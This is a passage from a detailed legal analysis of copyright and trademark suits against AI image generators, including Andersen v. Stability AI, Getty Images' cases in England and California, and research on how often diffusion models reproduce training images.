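| DeviantArt | Offered version 1.4 to its customers in a service called DreamUp | It trained nothing and only used someone else's model |

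Orrick did not require the artists to name each work that Midjourney had used. He thought that, with datasets of this size, it was enough that they had good reason to believe their works were included. That part of the ruling helps photographers who cannot see a company's training data.

DeviantArt had the best chance of being dismissed from the case. It warned that if using the model were infringement, millions of people who downloaded it would be infringers too. The artists had not shown any DreamUp output that resembled their work. Orrick still kept DeviantArt in the suit because of the allegations about what Stable Diffusion contains. Barry Sookman, a Canadian copyright lawyer, notes on his blog that Orrick did so without "any precise analysis of the issues".

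The claim against DeviantArt is therefore the clearest test of the model theory. If the theory fails, Stability could still be liable for copying images during training, but DeviantArt would face little other liability. That could change, because in January 2026 the artists asked to amend their complaint again, saying they had found additional copying by DeviantArt and Midjourney.

### Did Stability encourage infringement?

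The artists also accuse Stability and Runway of inducing copyright infringement, and they make the claim against Stability in two ways. The first is that the model is an infringing copy, so by giving it away Stability prompted each person who downloaded it to make another. The second is that Stability encouraged users to generate infringing pictures.

Stability objected that the second version rested on one word, "recreate", from a podcast. It also argued that the artists had identified no user who infringed, and that it had not induced the artists' own lawyers, who made the example pictures, to copy their clients' work. Orrick still found the claim plausible. On the facts alleged, he wrote, Stable Diffusion "was created to facilitate that infringement by design". Stability called any reproduction of training images a glitch, and Orrick left that dispute for later. He also let the claim against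 Runway proceed, because Runway had allegedly helped build the model and then offered it on popular coding websites.

*Cox* has since made this claim harder to win, because the artists must now show either active encouragement or a product with no substantial lawful use. Mostaque's remark is weak evidence of encouragement, since he described what the file could do without inviting anyone to do it. The artists might do better by combining the claim with the model theory. If the model is an infringing copy, every use of it begins with an infringing download, and Stability would have trouble naming a lawful use. Otherwise, Stability can point to lawful uses in the artists' own exhibits, which include pictures that Stable Diffusion made from prompts such as "chef" and "teacher", with no apparent connection to the artists' work.

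### Names on a list

Midjourney faces two further claims under the Lanham Act because its chief executive, David Holz, posted a list of about 4,700 artists on the chat service Discord and promoted it as a guide to the styles Midjourney could produce. The list included Andersen, Ortiz, Rutkowski, Gerald Brom and Julia Kaye. Midjourney also allegedly published, in a "showcase" on its site, pictures that users had made with the artists' names.

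The five artists argue that this publicity falsely suggested they had endorsed the product. Midjourney answered that the list was not false, because its generator recognises those names, and that Holz had said they came from Wikipedia and the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. Midjourney also relied on the *Rogers* test for expressive works, which helped Tesla defeat Alcon's claim of false association. Orrick declined to apply the test so early in the case. Musk had mentioned a film to make a point about the future, but Midjourney allegedly used artists' names to sell a tool, and Orrick was unsure whether that use was expressive.

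The list seems fairly weak evidence of endorsement, because few readers would think that 4,700 artists had all agreed to the use of their names. The showcase may be stronger evidence, since it linked individual artists' names with finished pictures.

The second claim is about trade dress, the overall look of a product that buyers recognise as a sign of who made it, like the shape of a Coca-Cola bottle. The artists say their recurring subjects and techniques identify their art in the same way. Kaye, for example, draws three-panel comics about her life in loose lines of even thickness. The artists describe CLIP, a model that matches words with images, as a "trade dress database" that lets users call up each artist's look by name. Users make the pictures, so the claim against Midjourney is for vicarious liability.

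This claim would protect something very close to style, possibly for longer than copyright would, because trade dress has no fixed expiry date. Midjourney cited a leading trademark treatise, according to which courts have "almost uniformly" refused to protect an artist's style as a trademark. Orrick acknowledged the point but thought that the CLIP allegations and the use of the artists' names made the case unusual enough to need evidence. The artists will probably find this claim difficult because they must show that buyers treat a look as a sign of origin, when many painters may share it, and that buyers are likely to be confused.

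It is also the claim that depends most directly on outputs. In June 2025 a magistrate judge refused to make Midjourney hand over training data from sources other than LAION. According to Midpage's *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (2025), the judge reasoned that training data has no bearing on whether Midjourney falsely implied an endorsement, and that for trade dress the useful comparison is between the artists' works and the outputs.

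### A long wait, and a second suit

Gathering the evidence has taken a long time. In their *Joint Case Management Statement* (2026), the artists complained that Stability had delivered about 100 terabytes of training data, in more than 260,000 files or objects, with no index. Stability replied that it had supplied the data as it normally keeps it. The artists also said they had struggled to find a machine learning expert willing to testify. Eight artists remain in the case, and McKernan is no longer among them.

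Orrick has postponed the summary judgment hearing twice in 2026, first from November 2026 to February 17, 2027, and then to September 29, 2027. He granted the second delay on September 28, 2026, and has written that he does not expect to grant any more. At the hearing, he will also consider whether to approve the class. The first expert reports are due on December 8, 2026, and there is no trial date.

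Another court may consider some of these arguments sooner. Evox, the car photography company, sued in federal court in Los Angeles in July 2026. EVOX Productions' *Complaint* (2026) names Stability, Runway, DeviantArt and Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. On October 12, Stability, Runway and DeviantArt asked the court to dismiss the case. They argue that training was fair use, that users make the outputs and that *Cox* rules out the contributory claim, according to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026). Stability adds that Evox sued too late over the training, because the model and the datasets were already public by October 2022. Copyright owners have three years to sue, though courts often count from when the owner discovered the infringement or should have discovered it.

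Stability also argues that the outputs share only a photographic "look" with Evox's pictures, meaning the white backgrounds, camera height and lighting. A plain picture of a car on a white background leaves a photographer few choices, as did the vodka bottle in the Skyy case, so Evox may need to show an output that nearly duplicates one of its photographs. The court has not ruled, and the hearing is due on January 11, 2027.

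## Experiments on how often image models reproduce protected images

The 109 near-copies that DeviantArt cited in the artists' suit come from an experiment published in January 2023. A copyright owner can emphasize that Stable Diffusion produced near-copies, while an AI company can emphasize how few it produced. The number depends heavily on which pictures the researchers tried, how many attempts they made and what they counted as a copy.

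### Near-copies from Stable Diffusion

In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) tested Stable Diffusion 1.4. They picked the 350,000 training images with the most near-duplicates and generated 500 pictures from each image's caption. A model normally gives different pictures for the same prompt because each one starts from different random noise. The researchers therefore looked for captions that produced at least ten nearly identical pictures, and checked those pictures against the training images. A pixel-by-pixel comparison identified 94 close matches, and visual inspection raised the total to 109.

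The figure of 109 counts the training images copied, not the number of copies generated, so dividing it by the 175 million pictures generated does not give the rate of copying. About one caption in 3,200 repeatedly produced a near-copy. The researchers had chosen the captions most likely to produce near-copies, so ordinary prompts should do so much less often.

The definition was also strict. A recognisable generated portrait of Barack Obama didn't count because it didn't match a particular photograph. A picture of Elsa in a new scene wouldn't count either, so the results have little bearing on most of the pictures in the studios' complaint.

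The close matches for the 109 images are strong evidence of copying, since they would not occur by chance. They also support the artists' theory that the model contains copies, but only of those images. Nasr and colleagues noted that technical and legal experts disagree about whether such memorisation means that a model "contains" its training data.

The experiment doesn't show that every near-copy infringes. About 35% of the images carried a notice that restricted copying, but several had Creative Commons licences, which allow copying under certain conditions. Some were pictures of products for sale, and a plain photograph of a product may have little protection.

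Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022) had used a looser definition a month earlier in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, counting any object, in the foreground or background, that also appeared in a training image with only minor changes. They gave the same model 9,000 random captions from its training data. About 1.88% of the outputs scored above 0.5 on a copy-detection scale where an exact copy scores 1, and the researchers saw a significant amount of copying in that group.

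That percentage could be too low, because the search covered only 12 million training images, less than 0.6% of the total. But a stricter threshold would reduce it. *Finding DoRI* (2025), a later study of memorised images, required a score above 0.7.

Some of the copying in this study would not infringe anyone's rights. For example, the model reproduced the wave from Hokusai's famous print, whose copyright has long expired. When the prompt contained a stock phrase from adverts for wall art, the model also put the same sofa into about a fifth of the pictures. The photographer of the original sofa picture might have a claim, but would have to show that the model copied more than the sofa's ordinary shape.

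### Why repeated pictures stick

Somepalli and colleagues found that the training images behind the closest matches appeared about 34 times on average, compared with about 12 times for a typical image. Most of the images that Nasr and colleagues recovered had at least 100 near-duplicates, partly because the researchers chose to test heavily duplicated images.

Training on a picture once adjusts the network slightly, and training on later pictures largely overwrites that adjustment. But when the same picture and caption are repeated hundreds of times, memorizing the picture becomes a very good way for the network to predict the noise added in training whenever that caption appears.

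How often a model reproduces its training pictures also depends on how long it is trained. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025) reports that a model first becomes able to make good new pictures and increasingly reproduces training pictures only with further training. *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (2025) reports the same order even in models large enough to memorise all their training data, and suggests stopping training early. A model has in effect trained longer on a heavily repeated picture than on the others, so it may start to reproduce that picture before it reproduces the rest.

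This account is incomplete. Marion and Wu (2026) point out in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* that a model that had fully memorised its training data would produce only copies, and that researchers still disagree about why practical models don't. Copying also doesn't always require duplicate training images. When Somepalli and colleagues trained a model on just 300 photographs of faces, it copied them extensively, but a model trained on the full collection did not seem to make exact copies.

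Nasr and colleagues found that Google's Imagen model reproduced 3 of 500 unusual pictures that each appeared only once in its training data. Stable Diffusion reproduced none of 10,000 such pictures. A model may therefore have memorised an illustrator's drawing that appeared only once in its training data, but the illustrator will usually have a much weaker case than the owner of a film poster that appears on thousands of websites.

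Developers can reduce copying by removing duplicate images from the training data. In a small-scale test by Nasr and colleagues, this cut the number of images a model reproduced from 1,280 to 986. The researchers expected removing duplicates to work better on larger datasets, where copying depended more on duplication.

### Are newer models different?

Much of the evidence still concerns Stable Diffusion 1.4, which came out in 2022. *Finding DoRI* explains that it was the only model with a comprehensive public list of memorised prompts. *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (November 2026) describes systematic tests of newer models as future work. A company with a recent model can therefore fairly object to being judged by a copying rate from 2023, but it can't cite a comparable public measurement in its own product's favour.

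Exact copying seems to have become much rarer in models whose developers removed duplicate training images, as *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) notes. But *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (Webster, 2023) found that some partial copies survive, in which the model keeps most of a training image and varies the rest, as when a shop shows different designs on the same photograph of a phone case. Webster recovered training images from several systems, including Stable Diffusion 2.0 and Midjourney version 4. A partial copy can still take enough to infringe, unless the repeated part is only a plain product shot.

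Some newer generators build a picture piece by piece, roughly as a chatbot builds a sentence. *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models* (2025) reports recovering 698 training images from one such model and finding more memorisation in larger models. But the researchers gave the model part of each picture to start from, which a user who only types words doesn't do.

### Ruling out other explanations

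Copyright owners can also rely on research that proves less than it seems to. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, reports that actual and prospective plaintiffs had asked about a paper claiming that text models could reproduce up to 90% of some books. The paper counted matches as short as five words, although researchers normally require about 37, and its prompts contained detailed summaries that could give away the text.

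Cooper compares this to asking a chatbot to repeat a sentence and treating the answer as proof of memorisation. Image experiments can have the same problem if the prompt already describes most of what counts as a match. A good control would be to give the same prompt to a model that was never trained on the work. If that model produced an equally close match, the resemblance would be poor evidence of memorisation.

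Failing to extract an image from a model doesn't prove that the model hasn't memorised it. Cooper distinguishes memorisation, which is a fact about a model's weights, from extraction, which means getting the memorised material out. Neither memorisation nor extraction shows that an output could replace the original in the market, which is a separate question under fair use.

A photographer who can't inspect a company's training data may want another way to show that the company had access to a photograph. *GenAI Confessions* (2025) examines whether someone can tell that a model trained on a particular image without seeing inside the model. Its test material includes 74 images apparently memorised by Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 10 apparently memorised by Midjourney version 6. These should be among the easiest images to detect, so success with them would not establish that the test works for an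 ordinary photograph. Even a reliable result would prove only that the developer used the photograph.

### Characters nobody named

*MMDT* (2025) found no evident pixel-level copying in its tests of image models, but it did find strong memorisation of concepts. Memorising concepts is closer than pixel-level copying to what happens when a generator puts Elsa in a new scene.

*Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested 50 characters, including Elsa, Batman and Mario, mainly on the model Playground v2.5. When the prompt named the character, the model produced recognisable images of about 60% of them. When the prompt gave a 60-word description without the name, the figure was about 48%. The words "videogame, plumber" were enough to produce Mario.

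The researchers chose descriptions that fitted the characters especially well, so the 48% figure does not measure how often users get characters by accident. These prompts resemble the studios' request for a yellow cartoon figure with goggles, while the Mario prompt is closer to the studios' request for a superhero fight.

*Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (Hoag, Modas and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, run in March 2026. The researchers work for the Sony group, which owns film and game characters. They gave 14 image models 1,809 prompts about 201 characters, celebrities and company logos. Every model produced recognisable versions of them in more than 10% of attempts, and six did so in more than 40%. The average rate was about 50% when the prompt named the subject and 27–28% when it only described it.

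In a separate check, the software used to classify these pictures was right about two-thirds of the time. It tended to flag protected material where there was none, so the true rates may be lower. Hoag and colleagues warn that recognising a character is not the legal test for infringement.

A recognisable character in a model's output is good evidence that the design was in the training data, but weaker evidence that the developer copied the studio's own films. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay, 2026) discusses a model trained only on Creative Commons photographs that could still draw Spider-Man, Mickey Mouse and Darth Vader. A plausible explanation is that people had photographed costumes and toys and shared the pictures under Creative Commons licences. The licences might not help the developer much, because a photographer can't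 license a studio's rights in Darth Vader.

### How well guardrails work

He and colleagues also tested two guardrails on prompts that named the characters. One rewrote the prompt in more general terms, which reduced the number of recognisable characters from about 30 of the 50 to 14. The other told the model what to avoid, including the character's name and typical features. Together they reduced the number to about 4, and the pictures still showed broadly what the user had asked for, such as a plumber who wasn't Mario. With Stable Diffusion XL, the number fell from 33 to fewer than 2.

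These results help the studios argue that Midjourney could do more without ruining its product. But the researchers assumed that the system already knew which character to avoid. That assumption is realistic for Elsa but much less so for the hero of a little-known web comic, whose creator would first have to get the character onto the company's list.

Of the commercial services that Hoag and colleagues tested, those from Stability AI refused about 1% of the prompts, while Amazon's Titan refused about half. The three models that the researchers downloaded and ran themselves refused none, which suggests that a provider's filter may offer little protection once a model's weights are public.

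Titan, a second Amazon model and a Runway model refused about 80% of the prompts that contained a name. Most of the named prompts they accepted were for logos, and they refused only 1–2% of logo prompts overall. A company that blocks images of Wonder Woman may still be exposed to trademark claims over logos. The refusal rates don't show how many lawful requests, such as parodies, the filters blocked, so a judge drafting an injunction would need more evidence.

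### A low rate on a large service

Suppose a service makes 200 million pictures a month, which is roughly ten for each subscriber that Midjourney admits it had in 2024. Suppose also that one picture in a million is a near-copy of a training photograph. The rates in this example are invented, but the arithmetic is simple:

200,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 200 near-copies a month

A subscriber who makes 200 pictures a month would have about a 1 in 5,000 chance of getting a reproduction of a protected image that month, but the company would produce about 2,400 of them a year.

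Pictures of characters could make the total much higher. If one prompt in 1,000 asks for an unnamed superhero, the service receives 200,000 such prompts a month. If one in 20 of the resulting pictures shows Spider-Man, the service produces 10,000 unrequested pictures of him a month. The studio could then complain of 120,000 such pictures a year, even though the company could truthfully say that they make up only 0.005% of its output.

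The total number of near-copies matters more for market harm and for an injunction, while a low percentage helps the company show that its service has substantial lawful uses. An average can mislead because near-copies probably cluster around a small number of famous pictures, so one photographer might find hundreds of copies while most others find none.

### Can software decide what is similar?

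Nobody can compare millions of outputs by hand, so researchers have built programs to do it. *AMCR* (2025) describes one that gives two pictures a similarity score and labels them as infringing if the score passes a threshold. This method leaves out several legal questions, including whether the shared parts are protected and whether the use is fair.

Liu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CopyJudge*, tried to follow the legal comparison more closely. Their system uses AI models that can interpret images to break two pictures into elements such as composition and colour, remove the elements that copyright probably doesn't protect, and compare the rest. Three copies of the model then debate the similarity score, and another gives the final answer. The table shows how often this system and three alternatives agreed with the researchers' labels.

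| Method | 4,000 general pairs | Cartoon characters | Artworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between pixels | 27% | 52% | 50% |
| Standard copy-detection software | 44% | 58% | 90% |
| Software trained on similar general pairs | 80% | 62% | 82% |
| CopyJudge | 76% | 92% | 93% |

The results for cartoon characters are strong relative to the pixel comparison, which did little better than chance. But they come from only 60 generated pictures of ten well-known characters, and the researchers themselves picked clear examples of infringing and non-infringing pictures.

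The general pairs were harder to judge. People had rated each pair's similarity from 0 to 5, and the researchers treated 4 or more as infringement. The published scores imply that only about 27% of the pairs met that standard, so a program that always answered "not infringing" would have been right about 73% of the time, almost as often as CopyJudge.

No court assigned any of these labels. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) suggests that a precise definition of substantial similarity may be impossible. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026), which tested a similar tool on written works under EU law, found it more reliable for very high or very low similarity than for borderline cases. Such a tool could still help sort a large sample, such as the subscriber prompts in the Midjourney case, if people then examined the doubtful pictures, which would probably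 include the Tesla slide.

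## Getty Images v. Stability AI in England: watermarks and imported models

The American suits described so far have not reached trial, but Getty Images' English suit against Stability AI has. Getty sued in January 2023, the trial ran for most of June 2025, and Mrs Justice Joanna Smith gave judgment on November 4, 2025. NIPC Law's *Getty Images (US) Inc and others v Stability AI Ltd* (2025) reports that Getty won parts of its trademark claim and lost the rest of the case.

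Getty's trademark claim was about its watermark, a grey, see-through banner with the name Getty Images or iStock. Customers who buy a licence receive a copy without it. Stable Diffusion had learned to reproduce the banner in images it generated. Getty's remaining copyright claim was that Stability had unlawfully imported the model into the United Kingdom.

### The claims Getty gave up

Getty had originally also claimed that Stability infringed copyright by training on Getty's photographs, that some outputs infringed copyright, and that Stability had infringed Getty's rights in its picture database. Getty dropped all three claims before closing arguments. It could not show that the training took place in Britain, because Stability, though an English company, had used rented Amazon computers abroad. Stability had also already blocked the prompts behind the disputed outputs, and the database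 claim depended on the other two.

The parties later disagreed about how the court should record the claims Getty had abandoned. In a short ruling on December 16, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (High Court of Justice, 2025), Smith dismissed those claims because Getty had pursued them "at vast expense" until the end of the evidence. But she wanted the order to state that Getty had abandoned them, so that nobody could later suggest, in Britain or elsewhere, that the court had decided them. The judgment is therefore no authority on whether training on photographs infringes copyright, or on how closely an output must resemble a photograph to infringe.

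### Had anyone in Britain seen a watermark?

Before applying trademark law, Smith had to decide whether Stable Diffusion had ever generated a watermarked image for a user in the United Kingdom. Both sides agreed that Getty needed at least one example of each watermark from each version of the model, because Stability had not trained every version on the same data. Getty didn't have to prove that watermarks were common, since Stability had not pleaded that the problem was too small to matter. Getty had also agreed not to rely on prompts that contained its own trademarks.

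Getty's expert, Professor Hany Farid, worked with its solicitors to test seven versions of Stable Diffusion. Their prompts included captions copied from Getty's websites, captions reworded by ChatGPT, new prompts in the same style, and a few short prompts containing the words "news photo" or "vector art". All five older versions produced watermarks. The two newer ones, Stable Diffusion XL and version 1.6, produced none in 2,600 attempts, although separate tests for the abandoned outputs claim obtained one from XL and three from 1.6.

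Smith disregarded most of these results because she had no evidence that ordinary users typed such prompts. One of the captions, about President Obama reviewing troops with the French president, was more than 60 words long. Stability produced a sample of 10,000 real prompts, and only one matched a Getty caption for five words or more. The match was "a flower in the middle of the desert", a phrase anyone might write.

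Smith did accept the short prompts as realistic. A real user had asked for "vector art" and received iStock watermarks, and another had used "news photo" to get a picture of Donald Trump in jail. Other users had posted watermarked pictures after asking for ordinary subjects such as two girls hugging or a Japanese temple garden. None of these users was known to be in Britain, but nobody suggested that the model behaved differently there, so she inferred that at least one British user had also received watermarks.

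Stability's internal messages supported Getty's case on the early versions. In July 2022, before the first public release, an employee reported a watermark in perhaps one of every 20 to 25 architectural pictures. In March 2023 the staff developing XL were still seeing watermarks and discussed whether to delay the launch. They removed watermarked images from the training data. Smith concluded that this had worked, because Getty's staff and lawyers had searched social media and found no watermark from XL after its release.

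This table combines her findings on the evidence with the claims that eventually succeeded.

| Version | Release | Getty watermark seen by UK users? | iStock watermark seen by UK users? | Successful trademark claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 to 1.4 | August 2022 | Yes | Yes | iStock: identical mark, and confusion |
| 2.0 and 2.1 | Late 2022 | Yes | No | Getty Images: confusion (2.1 only) |
| XL | 2023 | No | No | None |
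| 1.6 | November 2023 | No | No | None |

Nobody established how often the watermarks appeared. Stability ran 1,000 random user prompts through four versions of its model, making 4,000 pictures with each, and found no watermarks. Both experts thought the test was too small to give a reliable rate. If the pictures were a fair random sample, finding no watermarks in 4,000 would be compatible with a true rate of about one in 1,300. By October 2022, users of DreamStudio, Stability's image-generation website, had made more than 170 million pictures, so even that rate could mean well over 100,000 watermarks worldwide.

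Stability held better evidence in the more than 243 million pictures that DreamStudio users had generated, but said transferring them would take 472 hours and storing them would be very expensive. Getty chose not to ask for them. Smith thought Getty could not then complain about the gap in its evidence, which later hurt its claim of harm to reputation.

### Why Stability used the mark

A company infringes a trademark only if it uses the mark itself. Stability argued that it had merely supplied a tool and that its users had made the pictures. It relied on decisions of the European Union's Court of Justice, which had held that Google did not use a brand name by selling it to advertisers as a search keyword, that eBay did not use the marks in its sellers' listings, and that Amazon did not use a perfume's name by storing bottles for a seller. Under these decisions, a company uses a mark only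 if it does so in its own commercial communication, through active behaviour and with direct or indirect control.

Stability's barrister told the court that the user was completely in control of the model, but accepted under questioning that this was an overstatement. Farid compared the model with Photoshop, where an artist places every pixel. Someone who prompts Stable Diffusion decides what to ask for but has no say in what the model learned. Smith agreed, for several reasons:

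- Stability trained version 2 and its successors from scratch and chose the data and filters. It also took responsibility for version 1 when it offered that version through its own services.
- It could have removed watermarked pictures from the training data, and both sides' experts attributed the watermarks to those pictures.
- It charged for access to DreamStudio and to its service for software developers, and ran filters there on what users typed and what the model produced.
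- Nobody wanted the watermarks. Stability itself argued that they spoiled the pictures, which made it hard to claim that users controlled when they appeared.

The High Court of Justice therefore held that the watermarked pictures were Stability's own commercial communication to its customers, even though its terms of use made users responsible for their pictures. The same was true when people downloaded version 2 and ran it on their own computers, because Stability had trained the weights and written the code. Stability escaped liability only for copies of version 1 downloaded from web pages belonging to CompVis, the German research group behind the original design, because Smith found that Stability had not published the model there.

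This is a strong precedent against a provider whose model adds a logo that nobody requested. It is less relevant to a user who types "with the Disney logo in the corner", since that user asked for the logo. Smith noted that consumers' view of who is responsible may depend on whether they set out to generate the thing in question. The distinction resembles the one between the prompts "ice queen" and "Elsa" in American copyright law, but Getty had an easier case than the studios because it had excluded every prompt that named its marks.

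### Identical marks on identical goods

Getty relied on three grounds in section 10 of the Trade Marks Act 1994. Under section 10(1), a company infringes by using a sign identical to a trademark for goods or services identical to those the trademark is registered for. The owner doesn't have to prove that anyone was confused. A sign can count as identical despite tiny differences if an average consumer might not notice them.

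The iStock watermarks met this standard. Smith based this finding on a picture of spaceships with the iStock name repeated across it, which version 1.2 made from a "vector art" prompt. The goods were identical too, because iStock's registration covers "downloadable digital illustrations and graphics". Stability objected that people would not normally say they had "generated a digital illustration", but Smith thought an average user might well say so. But she did not accept that a generated picture is a photograph, even if people call it one.

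Getty's claim that the generated Getty Images watermarks were identical to its trade mark failed because the name was misspelled. In the clearest example from a real user, the image of the Japanese temple garden, the second word looked like "imaiges". Smith would have treated the watermark on a picture of Obama as identical, since its only error was a stray apostrophe, but she excluded it because the prompt was one of the copied captions. After seeing her draft judgment, Getty asked her to consider 17 more pictures made with "news photo" prompts. She refused because Getty had made no arguments about them at trial.

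A generator is therefore less likely to infringe under section 10(1) if it draws a logo badly, but that protection will shrink as image models get better at lettering.

### Would anyone be confused?

Section 10(2) covers signs that are merely similar to the trademark, if they are likely to confuse the public. As in American law, confusion includes thinking that the two businesses have an economic link, such as a licence.

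Smith considered three groups of users. People who download the model and people who connect their own software to it generally know how such systems learn, and would not think that Getty had supplied the picture. Many could still suppose that Getty had licensed its photographs for training. DreamStudio users needed no technical knowledge, and a significant proportion of them might think that the picture came from Getty. Stability pointed out that its own branding surrounded the pictures and that the photographer's name under the watermark was always garbled, but Smith doubted that people paying only moderate attention would draw the right conclusion from either.

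The best evidence of actual confusion was a message an American user sent to Getty in October 2022. One prompt had put the iStock watermark on well over half of the user's pictures, and the user asked whether the pictures were legal to use and how Stable Diffusion licensed material from Getty. When Getty denied any connection, the user replied that they had "kind of assumed as much". Stability argued that the user had therefore never been confused, but Smith thought that someone with no doubts would not have written. This is a single ambiguous message, but English courts can find a likelihood of confusion without evidence of actual confusion.

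Getty won on this ground for the iStock mark in version 1 and the Getty Images mark in version 2.1. Smith limited her conclusion to the pictures she had compared, because the model draws the watermark differently each time. For example, a blurred smear across a picture of an alien landscape would not infringe. A trademark owner complaining about thousands of outputs might therefore have to argue over them in groups, or even one at a time.

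### Harm to a famous name

Section 10(3) protects marks with a reputation and is the nearest British equivalent of American trademark dilution. It does not require confusion, but the use must weaken the mark's distinctiveness, damage its reputation, or take unfair advantage of it (free-riding). American federal dilution law has no separate category for free-riding.

Stability admitted that Getty's marks had a reputation and did not contest that consumers would connect the watermarks with those marks, so the dispute was about injury. To prove a loss of distinctiveness, an owner needs evidence that the use has changed the economic behaviour of its customers, or is seriously likely to. A court can infer this change from probabilities and normal trade practice, but it cannot guess.

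In its written case, Getty said that people would use Stable Diffusion to imitate its photographs without paying for a licence. That may be a real commercial threat, but Smith saw that it did not fit a claim about watermarks. A customer who did this would get a picture that still had a watermark and was probably worse than Getty's.

At trial Getty argued instead that a "proliferation" of watermarked pictures would weaken its name. Smith had found only a handful of relevant examples, all from older versions, and had no evidence of the total. She accepted that a clear watermark would bring Getty strongly to mind. In an ordinary case that might have gone a long way towards proving dilution, but here she would have had to guess how many watermarked pictures there were.

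One picture can be enough for infringement under section 10(1) or 10(2), but a few bad pictures are unlikely to weaken a name whose websites have 145 million visitors every quarter. If a reliable estimate from the DreamStudio pictures had shown many watermarks, it might have helped Getty a good deal.

Getty also argued that pornography, violent pictures and fakes would damage its reputation for authentic photographs. The experts agreed that Stable Diffusion's training data included pornographic and violent images, and Stability's staff knew that its filters sometimes failed. But a pornographic picture harms Getty's mark only if it carries the mark, and Smith dismissed this part of the claim for iStock because no pornographic picture carrying the iStock mark was in evidence. Getty's whole case under section 10(3) failed, including its claims of damage to reputation and free-riding.

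Stability wanted to appeal against the findings of infringement, but Smith refused permission in December 2025 because she thought the company was mainly disputing her view of the facts and had no real prospect of success. Stability gave the court a voluntary undertaking about its future conduct, and by then it had retired all the relevant versions. Faegre Drinker's *First Major Judgment on How UK Copyright Law Applies to Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore describes the infringement as limited and historic.

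### Can importing a model infringe copyright?

British law separates primary infringement, such as making a copy, from secondary infringement, which is importing, possessing or dealing in an infringing copy. According to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd*, a secondary infringer must know, or have reason to believe, that the article is an infringing copy. A typical defendant is a trader with a container of pirated discs, whom a British court can reach even if it cannot reach the factory that pressed them.

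For goods from abroad, section 27(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 poses a hypothetical question: would making the article have infringed copyright if it had happened in the United Kingdom? Getty saw in this a way around the problem that had ended its training claim. Its argument had four steps:

1. Stable Diffusion is an "article", and Stability brought it into the country by offering it for download.
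2. Making the model's weights involved copying Getty's photographs.
3. That copying would have infringed British copyright if Stability had done it in Britain.
4. The weights are therefore an "infringing copy", whether or not they contain any photographs.

Stability argued in response that an article must be a physical object. Smith disagreed because the Act treats storing a work electronically as a way of copying it, so an infringing copy can exist purely as a file. If only physical objects counted, a trader in pirated discs could avoid liability by supplying the same films as downloads.

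But she rejected the last step, because an infringing copy must at some point have been a copy. Getty's photographs had influenced the weights during training, but the weights had never stored them. Getty relied on an earlier case about PlayStation games, in which a judge had treated a computer's memory chip as an infringing copy even though it held parts of a game only briefly. Smith distinguished the chip because it had contained the copied material. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims* notes that Getty lost on both importing the model and possessing or dealing with it.

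The wording of the Act gives Getty's reading some support, because it defines an infringing copy by how someone made it and does not mention what it contains. If Parliament has defined the whole phrase, a court arguably shouldn't add a condition based on the ordinary meaning of "copy". But Getty's reading could be very broad. An illustrator abroad might photocopy a library book of bird photographs, study the photocopies and then draw an entirely original bird. If the photocopying counts as part of making the drawing, the drawing might be an infringing copy when it arrives in Britain. Getty could reasonably reply that the photocopying came before the drawing, whereas training is the process that makes the weights. Still, Smith's reading avoids the problem and seems closer to what most people would understand by an infringing copy.

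Her conclusion also depends on the facts Getty accepted. Getty did not claim that Stable Diffusion stored any of its photographs, although the experts agreed that such a model can memorise individual patterns in some of its weights. A copyright owner who could show that a model had memorised a particular photograph would have a stronger argument. A week after Smith's judgment, a court in Munich held that a language model can contain copies of song lyrics.

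### The appeal

Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy" because it was a pure question of law on which reasonable lawyers could differ. No court had considered the question for an AI model before, and the answer could affect other software too. She allowed Getty to raise all its proposed grounds without deciding that every one was strong.

The appeal matters beyond Stable Diffusion because companies can choose where to train their models. Under Smith's interpretation, a developer can train abroad and offer the model in Britain without committing secondary infringement, as long as the weights contain no copies. Getty's interpretation could make a model unlawful to import even if its training was lawful where it happened. A ruling in California that training is fair use would not protect the developer, because section 27(3)'s hypothetical test applies British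 law, which has no equally broad defence.

Getty took its case to the Court of Appeal in 2026. The BPI, which represents British record companies, intervened. Its members have an interest in the result because a developer can train a music generator abroad on their recordings, the way Stability trained an image generator on photographs.

Hogan Lovells lists Getty's appeal as pending. A win for Getty would still leave much undecided, as the title of Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* indicates. Getty abandoned its claims about training and outputs, so the judges have no finding on either to review. They can decide whether Stable Diffusion's weights are an infringing copy, but not whether a picture the model generates infringes copyright in a Getty photograph.

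## Getty Images v. Stability AI in the United States: trademark dilution

Getty's English claim for harm to its trademarks failed partly because nobody knew how many watermarked pictures Stable Diffusion had made. Getty is bringing a similar claim in California under American dilution law, which requires less proof of harm but protects far fewer trademarks. It first sued Stability in Delaware in February 2023. That court never decided whether it had jurisdiction over Stability's British company, and in August 2025 Getty withdrew the suit and filed again in San Francisco.

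On April 23, 2026, Judge Trina Thompson ruled on a motion to dismiss the new suit and let most of it go ahead. On dilution, she decided only that Getty had plausibly alleged that its name is famous.

### Getty's seven claims

The table follows Thompson (2026), in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss*.

| Claim | Getty's complaint, in brief | Result |
|---|---|---|
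| Copyright infringement | Stability copied more than 12 million photographs | Stability did not challenge it |
| False copyright information | Watermarks wrongly name Getty as the owner of generated pictures | Dismissed, with permission to amend |
| Trademark infringement | Watermarks are likely to confuse consumers | Goes ahead |
| False designation of origin | Watermarks suggest a link between the companies | Goes ahead |
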